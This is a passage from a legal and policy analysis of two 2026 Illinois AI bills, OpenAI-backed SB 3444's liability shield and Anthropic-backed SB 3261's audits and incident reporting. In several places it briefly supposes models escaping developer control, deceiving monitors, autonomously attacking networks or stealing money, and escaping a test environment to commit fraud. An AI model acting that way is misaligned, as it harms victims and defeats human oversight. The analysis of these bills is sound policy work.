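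The exemption for similar models gives this literal reading some support, because it waives only "paragraphs (1) and (2)", the publication requirements, which suggests that the drafters knew how to write a narrower waiver. But it is odd to speak of complying with a condition about how a disaster came about, as one would with a duty to publish a document. A court would probably have chosen the narrower reading, because the literal one would also protect a company that had caused mass deaths on purpose. The drafters could have removed the doubt by using "paragraphs (1) and (2)" again.

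A developer could also have complied with SB 3444 by following another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. The obvious candidate was California's SB 53, which had been in force since January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. New York's RAISE Act was another. Neither law contains a liability shield, but "substantially similar" probably referred to the safety rules. If a court had accepted California's law as similar enough, a developer that obeyed it would have received the Illinois shield without doing anything more.

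This route was stricter than the other two in that the developer had to be "in compliance" with the other state's law, so a promise to comply would not have been enough. Victims could have tried to defeat the shield by showing that the developer had broken California's rules.

### When a federal law would have ended the act

SB 3444 would have stopped applying if the federal government enacted a law or adopted regulations with "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. Unlike preemption, this would have happened under the act's own terms, even if Congress had been willing to let the act stand.

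The shield would have ended along with the conditions attached to it. Unless the federal law included its own shield, victims in Illinois would have regained their ordinary negligence claims. A federal rule could therefore have left developers in Illinois with more potential liability than before.

The bill did not specify how much overlap with federal law would have ended the act. A federal law that only required incident reporting might not have counted, because SB 3444 had no such requirement. A federal duty to publish a safety protocol probably would have. The White House framework of March 2026 would not have ended the act, because it only recommended legislation to Congress. The bill also left unclear what would happen to victims if a disaster occurred before the federal law but their case reached court after it.

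### Four disasters

No court has interpreted SB 3444, so its effect on particular disasters has to be judged from the text. In each of the following hypothetical cases, the developer was careless but not reckless, published both documents, and followed its protocol before release.

Suppose a man uses a model to make a biological weapon and seriously injures 80 people. The weapon is of a kind the bill lists, but the injuries are not a critical harm because there are too few victims. The shield therefore does not apply, and all 80 can sue the developer for negligence, though they still face the usual difficulties of proof in such a suit.

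If the same attack seriously injures 120 people, none of them can recover damages from the developer for its carelessness. The shield covers all of a critical harm, not only the part above the threshold, so the first 99 victims lose their claims too. The developer owes nothing for the worse attack, even though its conduct is the same.

In cases near the bill's sharp cutoff, the developer would have had a reason to argue that more people were badly hurt, and the victims that fewer were. The number of victims might not be clear for months, and a developer sued by 95 people could have claimed the shield if five more fell seriously ill.

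Read literally, the definition could also produce odd results. It covers death and *serious* injury, so a commuter who left the station with a mild cough might still be able to sue, while the families of the dead could not. A shopkeeper with $50,000 of contaminated stock might also keep a claim, because the property damage had not reached $1 billion. A court might well avoid these results by treating the whole attack as one critical harm, but the shield would then block claims from even more victims.

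Suppose a model breaks into a power company's network with no person directing it and destroys $2 billion of equipment. A person who did the same thing deliberately would be committing a crime. The damage is a critical harm, and the power company cannot recover its losses from the careless developer.

The answer is less certain if the model steals $2 billion from bank accounts instead. New York's definition covered damage to rights in "money or property", while SB 3444 mentioned only property. This omission suggests that purely financial losses did not count toward the threshold. A developer could reply that money is a form of property and that "rights in property" is a broad phrase. Even if the victims won that argument and avoided the shield, they might recover little, since negligence law seldom covers such losses.

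Finally, suppose a hacker directs a model in a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of equipment. The attack involves no listed weapon, so it can be a critical harm only if there was "no meaningful human intervention". A hacker who chose the target and guided the model through the attack surely intervened, so the damage appears to fall outside the definition and the victims can sue for negligence. SB 1047's definition, by contrast, expressly covered such attacks on critical infrastructure.

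This gap in the shield might have been smaller than it looks. If the hacker typed one instruction and the model then worked alone for three days, the developer could argue that the human part was not meaningful, though it would then have to make the awkward claim that its model had acted largely by itself. It could also point out that the definition covers conduct that amounts to aiding a crime, which suggests that a human criminal could be involved. The victims would answer that the hacker's instruction was the most meaningful part of the attack.

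### What the bill left out

SB 3444 would have imposed almost no duties. A developer that published nothing would not have broken the act, but it would have been unable to use the shield and would have remained subject to existing tort law. This helps explain why the bill contained no fines. Munis noted that the bill had no measure for enforcing the safety plan, whereas New York's June 2025 text had allowed heavy fines.

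The bill would have required a developer to state whether it used third parties to assess its models, but it would not have required an outside audit of whether the developer followed its own protocol. The first outsider to examine that might have been a judge or jury, after a disaster had happened.

SB 3444 also had no system for reporting safety incidents and no protection for whistleblowers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists both among the obligations in California's and New York's laws. An Illinois developer that knew its model had been stolen could have met the bill's publication conditions without telling any state official.

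Another weakness of those conditions was that a developer had to follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model. The protocol had to explain how the developer would monitor the model afterwards, but the developer did not have to do that monitoring to keep the shield. A company that promised to review suspicious chemistry questions every day and quietly stopped a month after release would still have met the conditions. Victims could have argued that the company was reckless if its staff knew that people were using the model to build weapons and did nothing, but recklessness would have been much harder to prove if the company had stopped looking.

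The bill defined developers to include those that had only begun training a model, so the drafters seem to have had unreleased models in mind. Yet the ordinary route to the shield required a report "at the time of the frontier model's release". If thieves stole an unreleased model and used it in an attack, victims could argue that the developer had never met that condition, and the developer could reply that the duty to report had not yet arisen.

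### Claims outside Illinois and claims by the state

SB 3444 had no clause on its geographical reach, although a large disaster could easily injure people in several states. It provided that a developer "shall not be held liable". New York's June 2025 text, by contrast, applied only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in that state.

SB 3444 could not have changed other states' tort law or removed claims under federal law, so a developer that caused a nationwide disaster would have been protected from only some of the lawsuits. American courts generally apply the law of the state with the closest connection to an injury, which is often the state where it happened. The bill would therefore probably have covered claims from an attack in Chicago, even those of a victim who lived in Indiana, but not claims from an attack in Indianapolis.

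But the threshold had no geographical limit. If an attack seriously injured 99 people in Indiana and one in Illinois, the developer could have counted all 100 to reach the critical harm threshold. The Illinois victim might then have lost their claim, while the 99 people in Indiana kept theirs.

The phrase "held liable" was also broad in the kinds of claims it could cover. Discussion of the bill focused on lawsuits by victims, but the text did not limit the shield to them. A developer could have argued that it also covered claims for public property damaged in a disaster, or a suit by the attorney general under another Illinois law. New York had avoided this problem with a clause that preserved rights and remedies under existing law. The same clause would have undone the shield in SB 3444, but the bill could have listed the claims it barred.

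## February 2026: the audit bill, Senate Bill 3261

On February 3, 2026, the day before Cunningham filed SB 3444, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat from Chicago's northern suburbs, filed SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have required the largest AI developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they had. The bill offered AI companies no protection from lawsuits. It would have taken effect on January 1, 2027.

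Representative Daniel Didech had filed a House bill, HB 4705, with the same title and provisions as SB 3261 on January 29. According to its official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026), HB 4705 went back to the House Rules Committee on March 27, though ten more representatives signed on as co-sponsors on May 8.

In the Senate, ten Democrats and the Republican Sue Rezin had joined Edly-Allen on the bill by mid-April, according to PRIA's bill tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026). SB 3261 went to Cunningham's subcommittee on the same day as SB 3444, so the sponsor of the liability shield also decided whether the audit bill got a vote there.

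### Which companies and which disasters

Most of the duties concerning catastrophes fell on large frontier developers. These were companies that had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that earned at least $500 million a year together with their affiliates. The count of operations included later fine-tuning. Unlike SB 3444, the bill had no alternative threshold based on cost, and it excluded universities doing academic research.

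The duties concerning children applied to large chatbot providers, for which the revenue threshold was only $25 million a year. To be covered, a provider's chatbot also had to be available in Illinois, have at least a million monthly users, and be foreseeably likely to attract minors. OpenAI, as the maker of ChatGPT, would presumably have had both sets of duties.

A "catastrophic risk" was a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model also had to do one of three things:

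- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A biological attack that seriously injured 80 people would have been too small to meet SB 3444's definition but large enough to meet SB 3261's. Three separate attacks that each injured 40 people would not have counted under SB 3261, because the harm had to come from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price would not have counted either, but a theft of $2 billion from bank accounts by a model acting on its own would have, because the bill listed theft and defined property to include intangible property.

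This definition, like the one in SB 3444, did not cover a hacker who directs a model in an attack on a power grid, because a human would be in charge. That exclusion preserved victims' right to sue under SB 3444, but under SB 3261 it spared developers from having to address such attacks in their plans. The definition also left out risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, so a developer might have argued that a chemistry textbook already contained what its model had explained.

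### The plan and the ban on unsafe models

SB 3261 called for large frontier developers to describe their safety practices "in detail", rather than in the "high-level summary" that SB 3444 called for. Each developer's plan had to explain how the developer decided that a model was dangerous, what safeguards it applied, how it used outside assessors, and how it protected unreleased models from theft. The plan also had to cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that a model would get around human oversight or speed up AI research in a dangerous way.

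The plan also had to be good enough to prevent "unreasonable catastrophic risk" if the developer carried it out successfully. A developer could therefore have violated SB 3261 by publishing the kind of minimal protocol that qualified for SB 3444's liability shield.

A separate provision prohibited a large frontier developer from using or deploying a model if that would pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 had a similar ban on release. By adding the word "use", the Illinois bill extended the ban to models that a company used only internally.

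The bill did not define "unreasonable", so the attorney general and eventually a judge would have had to decide how much risk was too much. Anthropic had objected to this kind of pre-harm enforcement in California in 2024 but supported SB 3261, as Munis reported. Anthropic had also objected to a new agency that would prescribe precautions. SB 3261 did not create one, but an attorney general's office has no experience building frontier models either.

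When a large frontier developer deployed a new or substantially modified frontier model, it had to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators had been involved. It could include this information in a system card, the report that many developers already publish with a new model. A developer that materially changed its plan had 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

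Companies could redact trade secrets and security details, but they had to explain each redaction as far as they safely could and keep the full text for five years. The bill also banned materially false or misleading statements about the risks or compliance with the plan, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

### Chatbots and children

The bill defined a "child safety risk" as the possibility that a chatbot, in conversation with a minor, would behave in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress if a human did it. Bodily injury included self-harm.

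The bill required large chatbot providers to publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing these risks, and to publish a summary of their assessments whenever they put a new or substantially modified model into the chatbot. These duties were lighter than those on catastrophes. The bill did not require the plan to be good enough to prevent unreasonable risk to children, and did not ban chatbots that posed such a risk.

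A drafting error may have weakened this half of the bill further. The definition of child safety risk covered only "a frontier developer's foundation model" in a chatbot that the frontier developer itself operated. Many companies could earn $25 million from a chatbot without training a frontier model, for instance by renting one. Read literally, the bill would have made such a company publish a plan for risks that, by definition, its chatbot could not pose. The drafters surely did not intend this, and a short amendment could have fixed it.

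### Reports and whistleblowers

Frontier developers of any size would have had to report a critical safety incident to the attorney general within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have had 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

Many reportable incidents would have come well before a disaster. They included the theft of a model's weights and a model's use of deception to escape its developer's monitoring, if that deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it did not count.

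Large chatbot providers had 15 days to report a child's death or bodily injury. They did not have to report severe emotional distress, although their plans had to address it. Members of the public could also report incidents, so a parent would not have had to rely on the company.

Munis described this system as a way to inform legislators and the public. The bill, however, allowed but did not require the attorney general to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, and it did not provide for publishing them.

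At least every three months, large frontier developers also had to send the attorney general, through a confidential channel, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Without this rule, the state might have learned nothing about a powerful model until its release, even if the company's staff had been using it for months.

The whistleblower rules were meant to reveal what companies left out of their own reports. Frontier developers and large chatbot providers could not use contracts or policies to stop employees from making disclosures that the state's Whistleblower Act protects. Large frontier developers also needed an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers and violations of the act. An employee who made a report would get monthly updates on the investigation. The company's officers and directors would see the reports every quarter,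 except any officer or director the employee had accused.

### The yearly audit

The bill would have required only large frontier developers to hire a "reputable" third party to audit them at least once every calendar year, with the first audits due by the end of 2027. It did not define "reputable", create an accreditation system, or prohibit the auditor from doing other business with the developer.

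The audit team had to include at least one expert in corporate compliance and at least one in the technical safety of foundation models, the general-purpose models that chatbots run on. An accounting firm could have met the second requirement by contracting with a specialist.

The developer then had to give the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the act, along with any other materials "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. Test results and internal records would probably have qualified. The bill did not mention staff interviews or direct access to the models, so an auditor who wanted either might have had to negotiate for it.

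The auditor's report had to answer three questions:

1. Had the developer complied with its plan, and if not, where had it failed?
2. Was any part of the plan too unclear for the auditor to tell?
3. Were the developer's redactions reasonable, and might any of its statements be false or misleading?

Under SB 3444, a developer could have kept its liability shield even if its plan promised daily reviews of suspicious chemistry questions and it quietly stopped them a month after release. Under SB 3261, the developer would have broken the law, and an auditor who asked for the review records should have noticed. If the plan had promised only "appropriate monitoring", the auditor would have listed that passage as too vague to check.

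But if the developer had clearly promised to review ten questions a week, and had done so, the auditor would have had nothing to report, even if ten was far too few. The auditor did not have to judge whether the plan was good enough or whether a model was safe to release, because the bill left both judgments to the attorney general.

The scope of the audit was also uncertain for a company with a popular chatbot. The audit section referred to the developer's "public safety plan", while the rest of the bill called it the "public safety and child protection plan". An auditor could have read this difference to mean that the audit didn't cover the plan's promises about children.

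The developer had to keep the report for five years and show the attorney general an unredacted copy on request. It did not have to publish the report or send it to anyone, so the attorney general might not have learned of serious violations found by an auditor unless the office asked for the report.

### Fines, and the right to sue

A large frontier developer that broke the act would have faced a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and a large chatbot provider up to $50,000, depending on how serious the violation was. Only the attorney general could sue to collect these fines. The bill set no fine for smaller frontier developers, though they too had to report critical incidents.

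The attorney general could also have made rules letting companies comply through a federal law, a federal guidance document or another state's law. The substitute had to be substantially equivalent to the Illinois provision it replaced, or more protective. The company also had to meet the substitute, which SB 3444's European route did not require.

Nothing in SB 3261 made a company pay a family because a child had been hurt. Munis misread the bill in writing that developers "would be held liable" if their model caused a child severe emotional distress, death or bodily injury. That list of harms comes from the definition of child safety risk, which determined what a chatbot company had to plan for. If a teenager died after months of conversations with a chatbot, and the company had followed its plan and reported the death on time, it would have owed nothing under the act. If it had failed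 to report the death, the attorney general, but not the parents, could have sought up to $50,000.

Other bills did address liability to users. According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, a bill from Rezin would have made the operator of a companion chatbot liable to users who harmed themselves because of the chatbot, if the operator had not used reasonable methods to prevent this. Edly-Allen put liability rules in a separate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which she filed two days after SB 3261. The Illinois Radio Network reported that House legislators discussed Didech's bill alongside a Chatbot Provider Liability Act that would have created new ways to sue.

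SB 3261 did not mention private lawsuits. Illinois courts rarely find an unwritten private right of action in a statute. Under the Illinois Supreme Court's decision in *Channon v. Westward Management, Inc.* (2022), they may do so only if the statute would be ineffective in practice without one. Since the attorney general could enforce SB 3261, a family would probably have failed that test. According to Capitol News Illinois, an amendment to SB 315, the bill that later became law, says the bill creates no pathway for private citizens to sue.

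The silence also meant that victims kept the claims they already had, and the act might have helped them. According to jury instructions published by the Illinois Courts, violating a law designed to protect life or property is prima facie evidence of negligence, so a jury may find the defendant careless on that basis unless the defendant rebuts it. A family could have argued that a developer broke the act by skipping a test its plan had promised. The developer might have replied that a "transparency act" is about disclosure, not physical safety, though the ban on deploying dangerous models would have made that argument hard to win. The family would still have had to prove that the skipped test led to the harm.

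The two bills compare as follows.

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any developer of a model that took more than 10^26 operations or cost over $100 million in computing | Mainly frontier developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, and providers of large chatbots with at least $25 million |
| Duties | Almost none; publishing a protocol and a report was a condition of the shield | Publish and follow a plan, report incidents and protect whistleblowers; large frontier developers may not use or deploy a model that poses unreasonable catastrophic risk |
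| Outside checks | None required, though a federal testing agreement was one route to the shield | Yearly audit of each large frontier developer |
| Penalties | None | Up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers and $50,000 for large chatbot providers |
| Effect on lawsuits | Bars claims over critical harms that a qualifying developer did not cause intentionally or recklessly | Creates no new right to sue and removes none |

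## April 2026: OpenAI testifies for the shield and Anthropic opposes it

SB 3444 and SB 3261 came before senators on the same afternoon. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate AI and Social Media Hearing Details* (2026) scheduled the online hearing for 1:30 p.m. on Thursday, April 9, with Cunningham as chair, and listed 47 bills.

### The hearing on April 9

Edly-Allen presented SB 3261 and two other bills. SB 3262, a companion to SB 3261, would have required an adult's permission before AI products offered certain features to minors. SB 3312 would have made frontier developers publish a plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state's emergency management agency. Senators were therefore considering three different approaches to frontier models, two of them from Edly-Allen.

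Cunningham presented SB 3444, which Cutinello described as "an initiative of OpenAI". In Springfield, that phrase usually means that an outside group brought the idea to the sponsor. The article does not attribute the phrase to Cunningham, though as the senator presenting the bill he was the most likely source. The phrase suggests that OpenAI did more than endorse the bill, but it doesn't establish who wrote the text, much of which came from New York's RAISE Act, or who added the shield.

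Cutinello also summarizes the bill incorrectly, as one that would *require* companies either to follow European safety rules or to make an agreement with a federal agency, and would protect them from liability if they did. In the bill's text, both were optional ways to qualify for the shield, and a company that did neither would have broken no rule. If Cunningham described the bill to the subcommittee in roughly this way, it would have sounded much more like a safety law than it was.

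Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for the bill, almost certainly on April 9. SB 3444 was on the list for that day's hearing, Tolomia was reporting OpenAI's support by April 10, and Niedermeyer confirmed in May that the company had testified in favor. But Cutinello, who quotes witnesses from TechNet, the Software and Information Industry Association and the Secure AI Project, does not mention one from OpenAI, and the General Assembly's page for the hearing lists no witnesses or positions.

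### OpenAI's case for the bill

Niedermeyer warned against a "patchwork" of state rules and argued that states should move toward harmonizing their laws with federal systems. Lehane had made essentially the same argument to Newsom the previous August. Schweikert (2026), in *Amid artificial intelligence explosion, lawmakers debate best path to regulate*, reported that industry witnesses that week urged Illinois to leave AI regulation to the federal government or, failing that, to copy other states.

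In April 2026 the federal government had no comparable rules. Congress had passed none, and Trump's December order had declared that companies must be free to innovate without "cumbersome regulation", so states that waited for a federal standard were waiting for something the president did not appear to want. States that went ahead faced the threat of federal lawsuits, but Schweikert noted that the Justice Department had not yet sued any of them over their AI laws.

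The harmonization argument fits the clause that would have ended SB 3444 once federal rules overlapped with it. It fits the bill's European and federal routes to compliance less well. Lehane had proposed such routes in California to spare companies duplicate work, but SB 3444 imposed so few duties that a developer taking the federal route would mainly have gained protection from lawsuits.

The shield would have made the patchwork of state laws worse, because a developer's liability for the same careless act would have varied by state.

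OpenAI's public statements that month were more general. Jamie Radice, a spokesperson, told Wired that the company supported approaches like the bill's. In the part of the statement Munis quoted, OpenAI said the approach reduced "the risk of serious harm from the most advanced AI systems" while still letting people and businesses have the technology. OpenAI did not explain in the statement how the bill would have reduced the risk. The most charitable explanation is that developers would have published safety protocols to earn the shield. But the largest ones already had to publish protocols under California's SB 53, so any extra safety would have come mainly from smaller developers.

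OpenAI gave Munis a second statement for Fortune, which also did not defend the shield. The company said it strongly supported efforts to improve transparency and reduce risk, and cited its work with lawmakers in California and New York on safety frameworks and penalties for noncompliance. It said it hoped state laws would inform a national framework.

This account of OpenAI's part in California is generous, given the exemptions Lehane had asked for. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois* says that OpenAI offered its support only once the law was clearly going to pass. The statement's reference to penalties is odder still, since SB 3444 had none.

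OpenAI did not directly defend the liability shield in any of the April remarks quoted here, and it later emphasized this, saying that it had been silent on the shield. It also did not say in those remarks that it wanted the shield removed, although most of the coverage by then was about the shield.

OpenAI faced several wrongful death suits from families of people who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. Gizmodo argued that these suits had almost certainly hastened the company's efforts to get ahead of new laws. That may be true of its lobbying in general, but it doesn't explain its support for SB 3444 well. The bill would not have affected those suits, because each concerned one death or a few, and the shield required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries.

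### Anthropic comes out against it

Anthropic publicly declared its opposition the following week, first to Wired, according to an April 17 report by Munis. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with US state and local governments, said that good transparency legislation had to ensure public safety and hold developers accountable, "not provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

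"All liability" was an exaggeration because the bill did not affect claims over smaller harms or reckless conduct, but the phrase was nearly accurate for most victims of the disasters the bill covered.

Anthropic's opposition was consistent with its letters on SB 1047, in which it proposed holding developers liable for weak protocols and warned against relying on disclosure alone. SB 3444 called for disclosure but removed that liability.

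Gizmodo, citing Wired, reported that Anthropic was also lobbying privately to have the bill substantially changed or killed. Cunningham, who controlled the bill's progress, was the obvious person to persuade. Moore reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each hired lobbyists in Springfield and had joined closed-door discussions about the AI bills that spring.

Anthropic backed SB 3261 and its House companion bill, HB 4705, but it is less clear whether the company testified for SB 3261 in April. Neither Cutinello nor Schweikert mentions a witness from Anthropic, so senators may have heard of its support only through lobbyists and the press.

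### Opposing a shield that would have covered Anthropic

SB 3444's legal protection was available to any developer of a frontier model, including Anthropic. The company had already published a protocol, signed the European code and made an agreement with CAISI, so it would have had to do little more to qualify. Anthropic was therefore lobbying against a bill that would have protected it, and for another bill that would have exposed it to yearly audits and fines.

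This is decent but not conclusive evidence that Anthropic meant what it said. Gizmodo, which sided with the company on the substance, thought some of Anthropic's pro-safety positions were essentially marketing. A company that markets itself as the careful one benefits from a public dispute over whether AI companies should be liable for mass deaths, particularly if its main rival is on the other side.

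The protection Anthropic was giving up may also have looked less valuable in April than the bill's text suggests. Experts already expected the bill to fail, so Anthropic lost little by opposing it. SB 3261 would probably have burdened OpenAI more than Anthropic, because its rules on children applied to popular chatbots and ChatGPT had a larger consumer audience than Claude.

Anthropic's support for SB 3261 is harder to explain as a tactic. The bill had sponsors from both parties, which gave it a better chance of becoming law, and it included the kind of pre-harm enforcement that Anthropic had opposed in California.

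### The rest of the industry

No other large developer seems to have joined the public debate. Cutinello, Schweikert, Munis and Gizmodo quote nobody from Google, Meta or xAI, which would probably all have qualified for the shield.

Their trade associations did comment, but mostly on other bills. In a statement on the day of the hearing, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2026), complained that several AI and chatbot bills used vague definitions that could cover ordinary customer service tools, and that "expansive liability provisions" could discourage companies from releasing useful products. On the privacy bills, it asked for enforcement by experienced regulators and warned that broad private rights of action lead to costly and inconsistent litigation. CCIA did not name SB 3444 in the statement.

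Jarrett Catlin of TechNet told senators that Illinois risked becoming a "compliance outlier" and asked for "clear incentives for responsible behavior" instead of a uniform set of requirements. Neither report of the testimony says that Catlin endorsed SB 3444, though a supporter of the bill could have described its shield as such an incentive. Meghan Pensyl, policy director of BSA, which represents business software companies, also testified (BSA, 2026).

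Andrew Cunningham, senior director of government relations at the Illinois Chamber of Commerce, told Schweikert that the state's existing laws were adaptive and that people who misused AI already faced possible legal consequences. The Chamber meant this as a reason for caution about new regulation. But the argument depends on existing law remaining in place, and SB 3444 would have removed part of that law for the worst cases.

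Ketan Ramakrishnan, the Yale professor who defends negligence as the standard for AI developers, testified at the hearings that many of the early chatbot suits relied on common law, which is made by judges. He said such suits "absolutely are not enough" as AI systems grow more powerful, but that they give legislators a foundation for other laws.

The associations mostly focused on stopping new liability, which made sense given the other bills on the list. Rezin, for example, defended the chatbot liability bill by arguing that large corporations should not be able to "hide behind a computer algorithm". OpenAI was asking the panel to reduce liability when at least some of its members wanted to increase it.

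AI money had also been an issue in the state's primaries on March 17, three weeks before the hearing. Schweikert reported that industry donors had spent millions on "pro-AI" candidates, with mixed results. The spending can't have made it easier for a Democrat to vote for a bill known as OpenAI's.

### How people reacted to the shield

Lawyers who followed AI policy harshly criticized the bill. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time" in a remark that Miller reprinted from the newsletter Transformer. Gabriel Weil, who had worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible".

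Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, argued at the hearing that the public agreed with the critics. He told senators that most Illinoisans supported regulating AI, especially to protect minors. He also said that at least seven families had sued AI companies after losing children to suicide, and that attackers had used advanced AI in several cyberattacks over the past year.

The group reportedly said that 90 percent of the people it had polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The figure is hard to use because the exact question, sample size, dates and funder do not appear to be public. A question about whether AI companies should be exempt from liability would surely get a different answer from one that explained the bill's conditions and its exception for recklessness. Most people would probably still have disliked the shield, but a group campaigning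 against the bill is not the best judge of how much.

A similar number circulated in favor of the audit bill, SB 3261. The Petition Site's *Tell Your Legislators*, which asks people to write in support of the bill, states that 89 percent of Illinoisans support it but names no poll. That many people are very unlikely to have heard of the bill. Presumably a pollster described it to respondents first, in which case the result would depend heavily on the description.

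SB 3261 gained another co-sponsor, Senator Meg Loughran Cappel, on April 14, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2026). The official record of SB 3444 shows no co-sponsors, only its sponsor, Senator Cunningham.

Even Cunningham may not have expected the shield to survive. He reportedly told Politico by email that such sweeping relief was "highly unlikely" to remain in the bill. This would fit a common legislative practice in which a sponsor files an interested party's preferred text and then bargains it down. A reader who commented on Miller's post in May thought the bill's language was a best-case opening position meant to create room for negotiation, and that the technology press had missed this.

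That plausibly explains Cunningham's role. It is a weaker defense of OpenAI, because an opening bid still reflects what the bidder wants. By the end of April, Cunningham had filed no amendment to remove or narrow the shield, and the subcommittee had not voted on the bill. On April 24, the Senate extended the committee deadline, which kept SB 3444 alive for another three weeks while the private talks continued.

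## The arguments for and against shielding developers from catastrophic claims

OpenAI did not explain in its public remarks in April why a careless developer should be immune after a disaster. A year earlier, Dean Ball, then a fellow at the policy organization Fathom, had made a much fuller case for shielding developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposed protecting them from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI, but only on conditions that SB 3444 did not contain.

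### Crimes committed by users

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. The victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer uses its electricity to commit a crime.

Ball thinks the case for protection is even stronger for AI, because intelligence is involved in almost everything people do. Courts normally limit liability to harms the defendant could foresee, but the developer of a human-level AI could foresee nearly any misuse. Ball imagines a world in which humans are still apes, and someone finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. If the seller of the water were liable for everything the drinkers later did, nobody would stay in the business for long.

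The spring example is a better argument against strict liability than against negligence, because a court applying negligence would ask whether the seller had failed to take a reasonable precaution and would not hold the seller liable for everything that followed. A developer also has more precautions available than a phone company, which cannot listen to every call for signs of fraud. The developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and Ball's own list of safeguards includes monitoring for illicit ones. Ball acknowledges that many industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country, but SB 3444 offered the protection without that regulation.

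The argument offers no support for half of the bill. Ball writes that few people would dispute OpenAI's liability if one of its models escaped a test environment and began defrauding strangers. SB 3444 expressly covered crimes that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention. If the damage had been large enough, the bill would have protected a careless developer in much the same situation.

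### Legal uncertainty

Ball warns that without a shield, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first standards for developing it. The questions they took up would depend on chance, and few of their cases would set a precedent, because most tort suits are dismissed or settled.

Plaintiffs would also tend to sue whoever had the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on a model from Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, whether or not it was at fault. Ball fears that a single bad ruling could set American developers back months in their competition with China.

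Developers have some guidance on how much care to take, though they are right that nobody can tell them exactly how much is enough. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that tort law relies heavily on industry standards. It argues that accepted practice for frontier models already includes documenting tests and safety measures throughout development and having a plan to stop if a system is unacceptably risky. The paper concedes that federal guidance offers no clear template for governance and reporting.

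The legal scholar Kevin Frazier had argued that norms around AI were too unsettled for tort law. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025), a law professor at Touro, replies that this uncertainty favors liability. He argues that experts disagree too much about the dangers of AI for legislators to write good rules in advance, while liability does not require experts to agree. A company that believes its model is safe can release it, and pay damages if it turns out to be wrong.

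A legislature could also reduce the uncertainty by telling courts what to consider when they judge reasonable care, as SB 1047 would have done. SB 3444 would have made many cases more predictable by shielding developers from liability, so the victims would have lost.

### Useful products and the cost of insurance

Fear of lawsuits can drive good products off the market. Ball recalls that by the 1980s an unpredictable liability system had panicked insurers. Makers of vaccines, airplanes and sports equipment, along with day care providers and local governments, struggled to afford insurance or could not get it. States later capped some kinds of damages and raised the standard for scientific evidence, which Ball thinks made the system more coherent.

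SB 3444 would have been an odd remedy for that problem, because it would have removed only claims over disasters that had not yet happened and left in place the suits developers were already facing. It might still have made developers easier to insure, since insurers tend to fear a single enormous loss most. But victims and their own insurers would have borne that loss instead.

Ketan Ramakrishnan's worry that developers capture only part of AI's benefits applies mainly to strict liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) responds that the government can reward those benefits directly with grants, tax credits and prizes. Letting developers avoid paying for the harm they cause is a poorly targeted subsidy, because it helps the careless most. Weil also expects investors to keep funding AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe, even when developers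 have to pay for its risks.

### One standard across the states

Supporters of shields also complain that liability varies from state to state. Senator Lummis's office blames a "patchwork" of liability standards for discouraging investment in AI for professionals such as doctors and lawyers (*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*).

Weil thinks this complaint confuses liability with regulation. A company may have to file different reports in different states, but the basic elements of negligence are much the same everywhere. Under strict liability, the company would not need to find out what counts as reasonable care in each state, because it would have to pay for the harm in any case.

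Weil does see an argument for a single federal liability rule, which could be coordinated with testing and insurance requirements. That argument supports action by Congress rather than an Illinois immunity that neighboring states lack. A uniform rule could also just as easily be strict.

### What a developer gains by being careful

SB 3444 offered the public something in return for the shield, because developers had to publish safety protocols to qualify. Outside experts can criticize published protocols, and a jury can compare them with what the company did. Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends on how much the threat of lawsuits improves safety.

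Weil describes the danger from frontier models as an externality. The developer collects the revenue while third parties bear much of the risk, so it has too little reason to spend money on their safety. Liability makes the developer pay for their losses.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer plans to release a model that has a 2 percent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. A $50 million precaution would cut the chance to 1 percent. The average, or expected, harm would fall from $200 million to $100 million, a reduction of twice the precaution's cost. A developer that skipped it would probably be negligent. The example assumes that the developer cares only about money and that the victims can prove their case.

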